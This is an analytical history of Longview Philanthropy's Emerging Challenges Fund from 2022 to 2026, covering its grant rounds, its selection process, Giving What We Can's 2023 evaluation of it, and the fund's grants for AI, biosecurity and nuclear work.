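# Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund: its managers and how it made grants, 2022 to 2026

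## How the fund was set up and made its first grants, August 2022 to August 2023

The Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) was a pooled charitable fund, open to any donor, that paid for work on risks from advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. It opened in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund and was renamed in November 2023. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the fund's official page, more than 2,000 donors contributed and the fund granted more than $3.5 million. Longview is closing the fund because it decided that its strength lies in advising major donors. The fund no longer takes donations. As of 21 November 2026, Longview had promised a final grant report on the page but had not posted it there.

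Longview Philanthropy (Longview), which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, chose the ECF's grants. It also advises large donors and recommends grants to them. Giving What We Can (GWWC), which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities and runs a platform for donating to them, took the fund's donations.

A pooled fund combines donors' money, and a grantmaker divides it among recipients. Donors don't choose the recipients themselves, but they benefit from the work of people who compare projects for a living, talk to other funders and have some idea how much money each recipient can use. How well the fund works depends on the grantmaker, so it matters who chose the grants and how.

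### The launch and the division of work

*Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Dhaliwal and Harris, 2022) introduced the fund on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 August 2022. Michael Townsend was a researcher at GWWC; Simran Dhaliwal and Kit Harris worked at Longview. Five days later William MacAskill, a co-founder of GWWC, published *What We Owe The Future* in the United States. The book argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Townsend, Dhaliwal and Harris expected the book to bring in many newcomers, and expected that donating would be the easiest way for most of them to act.

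Their model was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they thought that in the best case the fund could follow a similar path. GiveWell raised $595 million in 2021, according to Giving What We Can's *August Newsletter 2022* (2022), which also reported the fund's launch. But the ECF's grants over its whole life come to well under one percent of that amount.

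The idea for the fund came from GWWC. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, recounts that GWWC saw a gap for donors who wanted to support larger, more easily understood projects, and asked Longview to make the grants because of its reputation and matching aims. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), had earlier considered a "Legible Longtermism Fund" but, as Townsend understood it, lacked the capacity. From the launch until November 2023, Longview did the research and grantmaking, while GWWC wrote the launch announcement and the grant reports, which included a short statement from Longview on each grant. As of 2023, both were projects of one legal entity, Effective Ventures.

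Longview's staff already spent thousands of hours a year looking for projects to recommend to its donors. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), the first grant report, describes the fund's grants as a selection from the opportunities they evaluated in that work. Longview picked those that fell within the fund's scope and ran no separate search for the fund. The size of each grant depended on how much money the fund had and what the recipient needed.

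Organisations could not apply to the fund. When a forum user asked about open applications, Townsend replied that the fund would not take them at this stage but planned to review the matter within the first year. GWWC's report of August 2023 does not mention such a review. A later version of the fund's page, Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, says the money would often go to organisations Longview already knew well because it had given them early funding, evaluated them thoroughly or helped to found them. In other cases Longview would rely on evaluations by other funders. That is an efficient way to run a small fund, but projects unknown to Longview and its contacts had no formal way to seek a grant.

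### What "legible" and "fungible" meant

The fund's grants had to reduce existential and catastrophic risks, or promote, improve and apply longtermist ideas. The fund favoured legible projects, meaning that Longview could explain their case for impact publicly and donors could understand it without specialist knowledge. It also favoured organisations that would benefit from having many small donors instead of one large one, for instance because they spoke to the general public.

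Legibility was the main difference between the fund and the LTFF, which mostly made small and medium grants to individuals and young organisations, often to early-career researchers. Judging such grants can take a lot of inside knowledge. Townsend and colleagues called the LTFF's work extremely impactful but expected newer donors to prefer larger organisations. They named four that the fund would probably have supported if it had paid out that day: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Council on Strategic Risks and the Center for Human-Compatible AI received money in the first round, but the other two received none in the fund's first year.

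Large, respectable, easily explained organisations tend to have other funders, which raised the worry that the fund's grants to them would be fungible, meaning that they would replace other funders' money instead of adding to it. If a foundation plans to give a laboratory $500,000 and the fund then gives the laboratory $100,000, the foundation may cut its own grant to $400,000 and spend the difference elsewhere. The laboratory still ends up with $500,000, and the fund's donors have in effect paid for whatever came next on the foundation's list.

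Townsend and colleagues conceded that in many cases the fund's grants would free up money for other funders, but gave several reasons why this did not worry them much. Money freed for Longview's other work or for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, would go to similar causes, though they warned that donors who do not share those funders' values might not want to give. They thought the problem could shrink as the fund grew and could afford to find its own projects. They also expected many recipients to prefer a broad base of donors, in which case it would make sense for individuals to support well-known organisations while foundations supported niche ones. More money in the field would also lower the bar for funding, so additional projects would be funded somewhere. As a sign of how much worthwhile work went unfunded, they noted that the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm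 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round. Lastly, they argued that a pooled fund lets small donors coordinate through people who know what other funders are doing.

Most of this holds up, but the 4% figure is weak evidence, since a low acceptance rate could equally mean that most applications were poor. Townsend and colleagues also did not draw out an awkward consequence of the answer. If a grant is fully fungible, the donation brings about some other project in a larger funder's portfolio rather than the legible one described in the grant report, and that other project may not be legible at all. Donors attracted by clear explanations were to some extent being asked to trust Longview and Open Philanthropy with projects that weren't explained to them.

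### Questions from the forum

On the day of the launch, Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, asked two questions in the comments. One was whether a legibility requirement would screen out the best projects. Sempere wrote that the requirement might make longtermism easier to scale, but the best opportunities could well fall below the bar for legibility, and Sempere's intuition was that they did.

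A forum user called Linch thought the drawback was smaller than it looked, because a skilled grantmaker could refer excellent but illegible projects to another funder. Caleb, of EA Funds, added that such projects already had good options in the LTFF and FTX's regranting programme. Townsend agreed about referrals and accepted that some of the LTFF's smaller grants might do more good per dollar than a typical grant from the new fund, a view Townsend dropped in 2023 after studying both funds more closely. But judging by the databases of Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, Townsend thought much longtermist grantmaking already went to work that ordinary donors could understand, so the new fund would not run short of things to support. Townsend expected individual donors to fund more of the legible work and large funders more of the rest, and did not expect illegible projects to find it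 any harder to raise money.

This seems right as long as the large funders are there to take the referrals, but three months later one of them, the FTX Future Fund, was gone. Its team resigned on 10 November 2022, as *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported the next day.

Sempere also asked why these managers had been chosen. The launch post promised "expert grantmakers", but the managers' biographies on the fund's page were short, and none of the managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity. Sempere suspected that AI grants in particular could be "gnarly to evaluate".

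Townsend replied without addressing the rationale. Townsend wrote that the whole Longview team would contribute to the grantmaking, and that the named managers would probably do more than most. For grants outside the managers' specialisms, such as those in AI and biosecurity, Longview would rely heavily on other people who knew the field and on the work of other funders, including Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. Townsend thus came close to conceding Sempere's point. The forum wiki's entry *Longview Philanthropy* is also consistent with that point: in July 2022, Longview had a seven-month-old nuclear security programme and was still advertising for a grantmaker to work on other existential risks. Within the next year, the fund put $640,000 of its first $737,000, or 87%, into AI and biosecurity. Relying on outside experts is normal in grantmaking and can work well, but here it applied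 to nearly all of the money, and the FTX Future Fund had collapsed before the first grant.

The official pages do not establish who managed the fund in August 2022. The launch post refers readers to a list on the fund's page but does not name the managers itself. By April 2024, Giving What We Can was describing Simran Dhaliwal, then Longview's co-CEO, as one of the fund managers. Dhaliwal also signed the launch post, so was likely a manager from the start. Kit Harris signed it too, but that does not show that Harris managed the fund. Longview's current list gives the managers at the fund's end, so it cannot be used to identify the original ones.

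### The first two rounds

Giving What We Can lists nine grants for the fund's first year, four from December 2022 and five from August 2023.

| Round | Recipient | Field | Main use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | AI | Graduate students, affiliated researchers, infrastructure | $70,000 |
| Dec 2022 | SecureBio | Biosecurity | Scientists, an air sanitisation trial, a policy unit | $60,000 |
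| Dec 2022 | Rethink Priorities, General Longtermism Team | Longtermist research | Researchers and research support | $30,000 |
| Dec 2022 | Council on Strategic Risks | Nuclear | Policy development, advocacy, fellowships | $15,000 |
| Aug 2023 | ARC Evals (now METR) | AI | Staff, possibly computing | $220,000 |
| Aug 2023 | Wattenberg and Viégas, Harvard University | AI | A computing cluster, graduate students | $110,000 |
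| Aug 2023 | Nuclear Threat Initiative, biosecurity programme | Biosecurity | An expert workshop on state bioweapons programmes | $100,000 |
| Aug 2023 | Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | Biosecurity | Part of a research director's salary | $80,000 |
| Aug 2023 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Nuclear | Workshops and staff time on paths to nuclear war | $52,000 |

The December round totaled $175,000, about as much as the fund had received by then from 295 donors. Longview sized the grants to the money available and kept almost none in reserve. At that scale, the money was a modest addition to any recipient's budget, and the worry about fungibility applied fully.

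Longview also deliberately spread the money across causes. Giving What We Can explained that even expert grantmakers were very unsure which of the major risks was the best use of an extra dollar. The fund therefore supported work on each, in proportions meant to reflect how it might divide its money in future. It would stop doing this if one cause proved notably and persistently better than the rest. The proportions were a fairly good forecast. Nuclear work received 9% of the money in both rounds, and biosecurity received about a third. AI's share rose from 40% to 59%, while general longtermist research received 17% in the first round and nothing in the second.

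By August 2023 the fund had raised more than $750,000 from 598 donors. Its second round totalled $562,000, over three times the size of the first. The largest grant went to ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center that tests whether advanced AI systems are capable of catastrophic acts. It had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test GPT-4 and Claude before their release. Longview said in Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund August 2023 Grants Report* (2023) that it chose the project for its strong plan for contributing to AI governance and its promising early progress. The project needed millions of dollars more over the following 18 months, so it could easily use the fund's money.

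Longview gave a different kind of reason for its grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It judged the workshop to be probably the most promising work that the organisation's biosecurity programme "would not otherwise have funding available for". This is a counterfactual argument, based on what would happen to a project without this funder's money, and it directly addresses the fungibility worry. Longview restricted the grant to the workshop. SoGive, a charity analysis group, had recently published a post about the size of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reserves. A footnote in the grant report described the post as not directly relevant, because the restricted work was unlikely to go ahead without the grant. That reasoning is a little hasty, because an organisation with large reserves could in principle have paid for the workshop itself, so the reserves do bear on whether the work depended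 on the grant. The fund took no view on SoGive's findings.

Giving What We Can posted a copy of the December report on the forum, where one donor expressed thanks for the transparency and hoped for more in-depth reasoning in future, along with news of what the grants achieved. The August report described the recipients at greater length, but it still gave Longview's own reasons in about a sentence per grant and did not cover what the December grants had done.

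### Promised and actual reporting

The fund's timetable slipped early. According to the launch post, the fund would make grants about once a quarter. Two days later, Townsend told Sempere that reports would come "each quarter when we disburse funds (likely bi-annually)", which is hard to read as a single schedule. The first report appeared on 20 December 2022, four months after the launch, with a plan to publish reports about every six months.

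Under that plan, the second report was due in June 2023. On 13 August a forum user, Larks, asked when the next round would come, and Townsend replied that Giving What We Can (GWWC) aimed to publish the following week, with an explanation of the delay. GWWC apologised that the report was two months later than it would have liked and blamed delays in paying out the grants. Before a grant is paid, Longview has to carry out due diligence on the recipient, and the two sides have to sign an agreement. This time GWWC had waited to publish until all five grants had passed the checks. It had not done so in December, when it told donors that the recipients would have their money in January 2023. GWWC wrote that in hindsight it should not have given that date, because the checks and agreements were still under way and it did not fully control the timing.

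## How Longview investigates and approves a grant, and what a 2023 evaluation found

Longview uses the same process for all its grants, including the ECF's, and the checks that delayed the August 2023 report come near the end of it. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, a page on its website as of April 2026, describes the process from choosing a field to renewing a grant. Longview's *Our Grantmaking Principles* listed the same steps in September 2025, and Townsend referred to the same principles in 2023, so the process probably changed little during the fund's life.

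### From a field to a recommendation

Longview chooses fields before it chooses projects. It looks for neglected problems that it can make progress on quickly and whose solution would have a huge impact. Within each field, it looks for the areas where extra money would achieve the most. Before COVID-19, for example, it sought projects working on faster ways to produce vaccines, because it thought faster production was an unusually tractable way to stop pandemics. Longview's staff identify these fields and areas with outside experts.

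The same staff and experts then supply a longlist of projects. For the most promising ones, Longview works out what it would need to know before recommending a grant. In the first stage of the investigation, staff ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, which premises the case for it depends on, and how cost-effective it looks. They also ask how competent the key people are, how similar work has fared, why the grant might fail and what harm it could do. Finally, they ask what would happen without the grant, which mattered a great deal for the ECF because many of its recipients had other funders.

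In the second stage, staff try to answer the questions left open by the first stage and any new ones that have come up. They settle the final budget and make concrete predictions about the grant's effects, such as that an organisation will have hired three researchers within a year. Longview then recommends the grant if at least two members of its team regard the opportunity as "exceptional".

The two-person rule prevents one enthusiastic member of staff from pushing a grant through alone, but it is fairly easy to satisfy. Longview does not define "exceptional", and the published rule does not require either person to be independent of the investigation, so the lead investigator could presumably be one of the two. A sceptical colleague also has no veto under the rule. There is a decent argument for keeping the rule loose, because Longview practises what it calls hits-based giving, an idea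 from venture capital in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Requiring consensus would tend to rule out the unusual grants that this approach depends on.

Staff write a report on each grant they recommend, summarizing the path to impact and the main evidence. The report also gives the best case against the grant and Longview's reasons for recommending it anyway. It ends with numerical predictions and a plan for monitoring progress.

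### Approval, payment and follow-up

Ordinarily the report goes to a major donor, who can question it or refuse to pay. The ECF's donors gave first and learned about the grants afterwards, so the fund lacked this check.

Longview's public pages do not show who took the donor's place. They name the fund's managers but do not describe a separate vote by them. On its donation platform, GWWC told donors that everyone on the Longview Philanthropy team played a role in the fund's grantmaking, but this doesn't show who made the final decision. The managers may well have discussed and approved each grant in private, but the only approval rule Longview has published is the one requiring approval from two members of its team.

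After a grant is approved, Longview does due diligence. It looks into the recipient's governance, confirms that the organisation is registered with the relevant regulator, and asks about significant changes ahead. The money then comes either directly from the donor or from one of Longview's funds, which included the ECF. The recipient signs a letter confirming receipt and agrees to respond to later questions.

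Longview then checks in regularly with recipients. Staff ask whether the grant has made the world better, how it has performed against expectations, whether it has changed their view of that type of work, and whether they would make it again. If a recipient wants more money, Longview investigates again, which is a good safeguard against renewing a grant out of habit once the relationship is friendly.

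Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal to donors on the Effective Altruism Forum, advertised grantmakers who could act on urgent opportunities "within days", although the whole process sounds slow. Acting that fast would be difficult with an unfamiliar organisation, but the fund often favoured ones Longview already knew, and staff might have done most of the investigation into those before the opportunity arose.

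### How Giving What We Can evaluated the fund

A funder's website description of its own process is weak evidence of what it does. The main outside evidence comes from Townsend, who evaluated the ECF for GWWC in November 2023 and saw some of Longview's private documents.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) tries to work out which evaluators and grantmakers deserve trust, then relies on them when it advises donors, rather than evaluating individual charities itself. It began studying them systematically in 2023, and GWWC's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* summarises the six evaluations in that first round. GWWC had asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluators they might start to rely on if a review came out well. Longview was named by six of them, more than any other evaluator except the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing.

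GWWC spent only about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, and much of that went on planning, internal discussion and correspondence. Townsend had some private information about all of the ECF's grants. For several grants, this included nearly the full case for funding them. For the rest, Townsend saw only what Longview had told donors, which generally covered fewer considerations than staff had weighed internally. Longview had also removed identifying details from some of the documents to protect sensitive information.

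Townsend also had access to some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations. These mattered because the ECF's grants were often fungible, so donors to the fund were partly supporting Longview's other work. But six is a small sample, and Townsend does not say who chose them. If Longview did, they may be better than its average work. Townsend saw only one case in which Longview investigated a grant thoroughly and then did not fund it, so the evaluation contains very little evidence on how Longview rejects projects.

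Townsend and a colleague, Sjir Hoeijmakers, who gave extensive input, did not have deep expertise across the fund's fields. They asked outsiders for comments only after they had a draft. Townsend called the study a "minimum-viable-product" and admitted that readers would have to trust GWWC's judgement to a significant extent.

That trust is harder to give because GWWC was judging a fund that it had started and Townsend had helped to launch. GWWC and Longview also both belonged to Effective Ventures. In December 2022, shortly before the fund's first grant report, GWWC told a critic on the forum that its connections were "regularly in tension with avoiding conflicts of interest".

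Townsend disclosed all this prominently. Partway through the evaluation, GWWC also handed the fund's communications to Longview to reduce the conflict. The legal tie was due to end too, because the trustees of EV UK, the British arm of Effective Ventures, decided in November 2023 to turn all the projects it sponsored into independent organisations, according to its accounts (EV UK, 2025). These steps helped with future evaluations more than with the one under way. There may also have been another connection, since Longview Philanthropy writes on its staff page that the ECF's grants had "input from the Giving What We Can research team". Longview does not explain what the input was or when GWWC gave it. If it came before the evaluation, the evaluators had contributed to the grants they were assessing.

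The conflict is clearest in one of Townsend's reasons for recommending the ECF. GWWC was setting up its Risks and Resilience Fund, a default option for donors who want to reduce catastrophic risks, and the ECF's scope and structure suited this purpose. But GWWC had asked Longview to create a fund of that kind. Townsend acknowledged the conflict here too, but still counted the match in the ECF's favour. The match is a good reason for GWWC to use the ECF, but it isn't evidence that the ECF's grants were good.

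### A grant followed from referral to renewal

Townsend's evidence on the grants themselves is more useful. The report describes one ECF grant in some depth without naming the recipient.

Another funder had referred the project to Longview. There seemed to be good reasons for the ECF in particular to fund it, but they were confidential. Longview consulted two independent advisers, whom Townsend considered arguably among the best-qualified people for the job, and also questioned the previous funder, who had technical expertise. Its staff collected references on the people who would do the work and considered what would happen without the grant. They examined the technical details in a depth that impressed Townsend and explained them clearly enough for a non-specialist. Longview also considered the grant's size, planned how to follow it up, and made some of the funding conditional on performance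 in the first year.

Townsend looked for significant gaps or bad inferences in the reasoning and found none. This is encouraging, and the conditional funding is especially so, because it gave Longview a practical reason to check the results. But Townsend had no direct experience of the technical area and had to take most of the key premises from Longview and its advisers. A reviewer in that position would be unlikely to notice if a thorough, logical argument started from a mistaken premise. Donors can't check how the project turned out either, because they don't know which one it was.

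A second example, an older Longview grant from outside the ECF, was a better test because GWWC knew the recipient. Several funders wanted to support it, which gave each a reason to hold back and hope that another would pay. Longview had calculated its contribution with the aim of avoiding this, and it removed the calculation from the documents that Townsend saw. Longview had examined the recipient's own impact evaluation, discussed possible conflicts of interest and set out how the grant might fail. But it recorded only positive points about the people involved, which Townsend read as a lack of even-handedness.

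Longview had forecast key measures of the recipient's performance. Its two follow-up documents did not fully assess whether those forecasts had come true, so GWWC checked them against public information and found that the recipient had met or exceeded them. This is the only test of Longview's expectations against results that Townsend describes in the evaluation. The result is good for Longview, but one success is weak evidence about a funder that expects many of its grants to fail.

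### Advisers, ranking and the missing bar

Longview's network of advisers was larger than Townsend had expected. Longview keeps an annotated list of them, which Townsend saw but could not publish. The advisers had directly discussed the case for and against many of the grants. This partly answers the doubts Nuño Sempere raised at the launch about the managers' expertise. Townsend thought the network allowed Longview to make grants in areas where its own staff lacked technical expertise, and that the staff could generally engage with many of the details themselves.

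Donors had to take this on trust as well. Longview's website names only a few advisers, and as of November 2026 its listed advisory board has three members, all of whom work in philanthropy or give money themselves. Longview has good reason to keep the longer list private, since experts may speak more frankly about colleagues if nobody knows that Longview consulted them. But outsiders then can't see whether the advisers disagree with one another or have ties to the recipients.

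Longview ranks projects roughly and informally, then funds the highest-ranked ones. It also considers saving the money for later or passing an opportunity to another funder. Townsend preferred this to judging each grant alone, which seems right because a project can look excellent when there is nothing better to compare it with.

Townsend found plenty of indirect evidence that Longview coordinated with other funders, including references to Longview and another funder agreeing how much each would give and sharing their internal reasoning. Townsend was confident that this happened but had not checked detailed examples. That omission matters because Townsend answered the worry about fungibility by saying that replacing another funder's money can be fine as long as funders coordinate well.

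The main weakness was that some investigations were much less thorough than others, and at least one included very little about how large the grant should be. Part of the variation may have come from how much Longview chose to share. Larger grants also tended to have longer write-ups, as one would hope.

Forecasts were optional, and Longview told GWWC that it checked their accuracy only when it renewed a grant. This fits poorly with the published process, in which predictions are a standard part of an investigation and Longview compares the grant with expectations at every check-in. Checking only at renewal also biases the record, because Longview is more likely to consider renewing grants that have gone well. The forecasts it never revisits probably include many of its worst, which are the ones it most needs to check to assess its judgement.

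Longview also had no standard measure of how much good a grant would do, and no fixed bar that a grant had to clear. Several other evaluators in the 2023 round, including the LTFF, used such systems. When Townsend raised this, Longview replied that setting a bar and updating it as its reserves and expectations of future opportunities changed would take a lot of time away from finding and assessing grants. It said it made few enough grants to keep track of their relative merits without a bar, and would consider changing its approach if the number grew too large for that.

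The reply persuaded Townsend, and it is reasonable for a fund that made nine grants in its first year, because a small team can keep nine projects in mind. But a ranking only shows which of the available projects is best. To decide whether to spend the money now or save it, the team also needs some idea of what is good enough. Without a written standard, people outside Longview cannot easily tell whether that idea has changed over time. By November 2026, Longview listed fourteen people in its AI and nuclear programmes, which suggests that it was making many more grants by then, but its published process still contained no fixed standard beyond the word "exceptional".

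Townsend also criticized the public grant reports for leaving out the downsides that Longview considered internally, and GWWC accepted most of the blame for the omission.

### The comparison with the Long-Term Future Fund

GWWC evaluated the LTFF in the same round and recommended both funds. In the time it had, it could not determine which would make better use of an extra dollar, so it planned to split the Risks and Resilience Fund's money equally between them, without concluding that they were equally good.

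The two funds worked very differently. The LTFF took applications. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, according to its departing chair's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Its grants averaged about $35,000, compared with about $82,000 for the ECF's first nine. Longview could therefore spend more time on each grant and explain it more fully.

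GWWC thought that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but that the fund needed to record its reasoning better and answer applicants faster. It attributed most of these problems to a large rise in applications, which the fund had struggled to keep up with. Townsend judged that the ECF's processes had less room for improvement, but warned that this did not mean its grants did more good. The LTFF was more likely to support projects that would otherwise go unfunded, while the ECF was more likely to support projects that larger funders would have paid for.

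Donors who trusted those funders had little reason to mind this, and could reasonably prefer Longview's more careful investigations. Despite its slower replies and sparser records, the LTFF was the more natural choice for donors who wanted to fund projects that would not happen without their donation.

GWWC also recommended the ECF because it did not know of a clearly better alternative. This was a lenient test, since GWWC had evaluated only two grantmakers in the field and recommended both. It had not yet studied an obvious competitor, the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund run by Founders Pledge. Still, a favourable result was not automatic, as GWWC decided in the same round not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' charity recommendations or its Movement Grants programme.

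### No second evaluation

GWWC did not evaluate the ECF again. Its 2024 round covered global health and animal welfare, and *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* carried forward the 2023 verdict on the ECF and the LTFF. In 2025 GWWC doubled the time it spent on each organisation to about 20 researcher-days but studied only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, according to *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. Its forum post announcing those results, *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, placed new evaluations of both funds "among our next priorities".

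Both funds began to close before that happened. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), GWWC approached eight evaluators of work on catastrophic risks in 2026, and only Longview's separate Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready to be evaluated. GWWC aimed to have results on that fund by December 2026 and planned further evaluations for early 2027.

GWWC did have an argument for letting an old verdict stand. In 2024, when it stopped recommending a charity partly because its evidence was out of date, it explained that it expected grantmakers' methods to change more slowly than an individual charity's programmes. That is plausible for a written process like Longview's, but less convincing for the quality of staff's judgements within it. GWWC seems to have agreed about other funds. It decided not to recommend Founders Pledge's global health fund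 in 2024 partly because the senior researcher in charge had just left, and it would not apply its LTFF evaluation to the successor fund, which had a different scope and a new team.

The 2023 evaluation could cover only the grants the ECF had made by then. The nine grants from its first year made up about a fifth of the money the fund eventually paid out. GWWC still relied on the evaluation until the end. It planned to split donations that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 between the ECF and the LTFF for their final rounds.

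## Selection tests and public reports under Longview, November 2023 to 2025

In November 2023 the Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), and Longview took over writing its grant reports from Giving What We Can (GWWC). GWWC wrote to all previous donors about the change on 28 November. According to Townsend, the grantmaking did not materially change, since Longview had always chosen the grants. The fund's stated purpose shifted slightly, to addressing global security risks from emerging technologies. The Longtermism Fund had also supported work that promoted or developed longtermist ideas, and one of its first four grants went to such work. None of the grants Longview listed for late 2023 or 2024 was for longtermist research.

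### The case against each grant

Longview also inherited a fault in the public reports, which gave donors its reasons for liking a project but left out the possible downsides and the case against funding it. Longview's staff had considered at least one of these in almost every case where Townsend could see the internal reasoning behind an ECF grant.

GWWC accepted much of the blame because it had written the reports with Longview's help. Townsend thought Longview's statements in them summed up its internal view well, but that the reports were of limited use to donors who wanted to follow the thinking behind a grant. The LTFF published less about its grants, but what it published seemed more balanced. Townsend asked for only two improvements in the evaluation's conclusion, and one was more even-handed communication.

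Including the case against each grant in the public report should have been easy, because Longview already writes up the best version of it for the major donors it advises and could have copied a few sentences. There are decent reasons to hold some of this back. A small organisation could suffer if a funder published its doubts about the director, and staff might write less frankly if they expected the public to read their notes. These reasons justify leaving out remarks about people and confidential plans, but not ordinary risks, such as the chance that a policy paper will change nothing.

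Longview's first report of its own covered December 2023, according to a copy of the fund's former page kept by Granted AI, a grant-search site. Three recipients on Longview's later list for 2023 are missing from Giving What We Can's list of the fund's grants, which ends with August 2023, so they presumably make up the small December round. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, received $100,000. Blueprint Biosecurity received $50,000 for research on far-UVC, a type of light that kills airborne pathogens and appears to be safe for people. Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute received $20,000 for work on bias in decisions about nuclear weapons.

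### Two extra tests

An ECF grant had to meet Longview's usual criteria, and Longview then applied two tests specific to the fund. The first was whether the project had a legible theory of impact, meaning that many kinds of donors could follow the explanation of how its activities would do good and find it convincing. The second was whether the project would benefit from having many donors instead of a single large one.

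Both tests date from the fund's launch, but their strictness changed. In August 2023, GWWC described the fund as favouring organisations that had a transparent case for their cost-effectiveness "and/or" would benefit from having many donors, so either was enough. When Longview Philanthropy announced its 2024 report on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said that it preferred projects that passed both tests. By November 2025, it had tightened the legibility test by requiring the case for a project to be public as well as compelling and transparent. It had also relaxed the test about many donors, writing that certain organisations "sometimes" benefit from a broad base of donors and that the fund's recipients "often, though not always" passed this test.

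Longview was candid in telling donors this, and it would have been silly to reject an excellent project merely because one rich person could have funded it just as well. Still, this test was the fund's best answer to the awkward question of why the public should fund a project at all when Longview advises people who could cover the whole cost. A grant that failed the test differed from Longview's other grants only in its legibility, and large donors can fund legible projects too.

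Townsend acknowledged in the evaluation that preferring legible work, which Sempere had questioned at the launch, and spreading money over several causes could both reduce the fund's cost-effectiveness. Townsend thought the fund was a poor fit for donors who expect illegible projects to be the best, or who are convinced that one cause is better than the others.

### Emergency money for the EU's code

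In 2024, Longview made the grants that it held up as a model for the fund. They went to six civil society organisations that the European Union had invited to help draft the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act, its main law on AI. The code sets out how companies that make general-purpose AI models can meet their obligations under the Act. Longview gave the six organisations $733,000 in what it called emergency support, an average of about $122,000 each. This was 57% of the roughly $1.29 million in grants that it listed for the year.

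Longview gave three reasons why the grants suited the ECF. They passed the legibility test because providing expertise to the people who decide how the Act works in practice was important and easy to explain. They passed the test about many donors because the organisations needed varied sources of money to remain "credibly independent from any single interest group". The need was also urgent, and the fund could pay quickly.

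A group that argues for stricter rules on AI companies looks less independent, and is easier to dismiss, if all its money comes from one billionaire, and much easier if the money comes from a rival company. Small donations from a couple of thousand people are a good defence against that criticism, but only a partial one, because Longview decides whether the group gets the grant and whether it gets another. A critic could fairly say that the six organisations would still have to keep a single grantmaker happy, however many donors it had. Money from the ECF probably helped their independence most where they already had several other funders.

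Speed is a more straightforward advantage. Advice on a draft is of little use once the text is settled, and groups that have to hire someone to give that advice need the money even earlier. Donors gave to the ECF before Longview chose the grants, so Longview did not have to wait for their approval, and here the lack of that check was useful. The delays of August 2023 had shown that a quick decision doesn't guarantee a quick payment, and Longview's announcement gave no dates that would let donors judge how fast the money arrived.

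The grants also fit the fund's answer to the fungibility worry better than most of the earlier ones did. Longview said it wanted the ECF to move quickly on clear opportunities that other philanthropists overlooked or were badly placed to support. If that was true of the six organisations, the ECF's donors paid for the organisations' work rather than freeing up another funder's money. Longview offered no evidence of this in the announcement, such as a funder that had said no or a post that would have stayed empty.

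It also did not mention any doubts about the grants there, although Townsend had asked Longview to share such considerations and some are easy to think of. Companies with far larger policy teams also wanted to influence the code, and six non-profits might have little effect on the final text. Longview was also putting more than half of a year's grants into a single drafting process, so those grants would tend to succeed or fail together. These doubts do not make the grants a mistake, because they were a gamble on timing and a fund that practises hits-based giving should take some gambles of that kind.

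### The rest of the 2024 grants

Longview listed four more grants for the year. The largest was $210,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute in Washington, to promote non-nuclear ways of deterring attacks. The council had received $15,000 in the fund's first round. Two grants of $150,000 each went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical expertise in the US government, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises on AI and biosecurity policy. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Hawaii, received $50,000 for Track II dialogues (unofficial talks among experts and former officials) between the United States and China.

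Biosecurity had received about a third of the money in each of the first two rounds. In 2024 no grant on the list was for biosecurity alone, and only the summary of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's grant mentioned it. Longview did not explain the change in its announcement. The reason may be the size of the European grants, which left much less for everything else.

### What became of the 2023 grants

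In December 2022 a donor had asked for news of what the fund's grants achieved. The 2024 report included updates on all eight grants from 2023, and Longview summarized each in one line in its announcement. Longview also starred some projects. For 2023, a star meant that the project had received more money from Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or one of its partners, on Longview's recommendation.

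| 2023 recipient | ECF grant | Starred | Longview's update, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (formerly ARC Evals) | $220,000 | Yes | Automated its evaluations of AI |
| Harvard University | $110,000 | Yes | Studied language models' beliefs and guardrails |
| FAR.AI | $100,000 | No | Found weaknesses in superhuman AI |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $100,000 | No | Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention |
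| Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | $80,000 | No | Added to research funding on catastrophic biological risks |
| Carnegie Endowment | $52,000 | Yes | Showed that risks of escalation are highly uncertain |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | $50,000 | Yes | Prompted Project AIR, a plan for far-UVC |
| Brown University and Oregon Research Institute | $20,000 | Yes | Protected nuclear decisions from bias |

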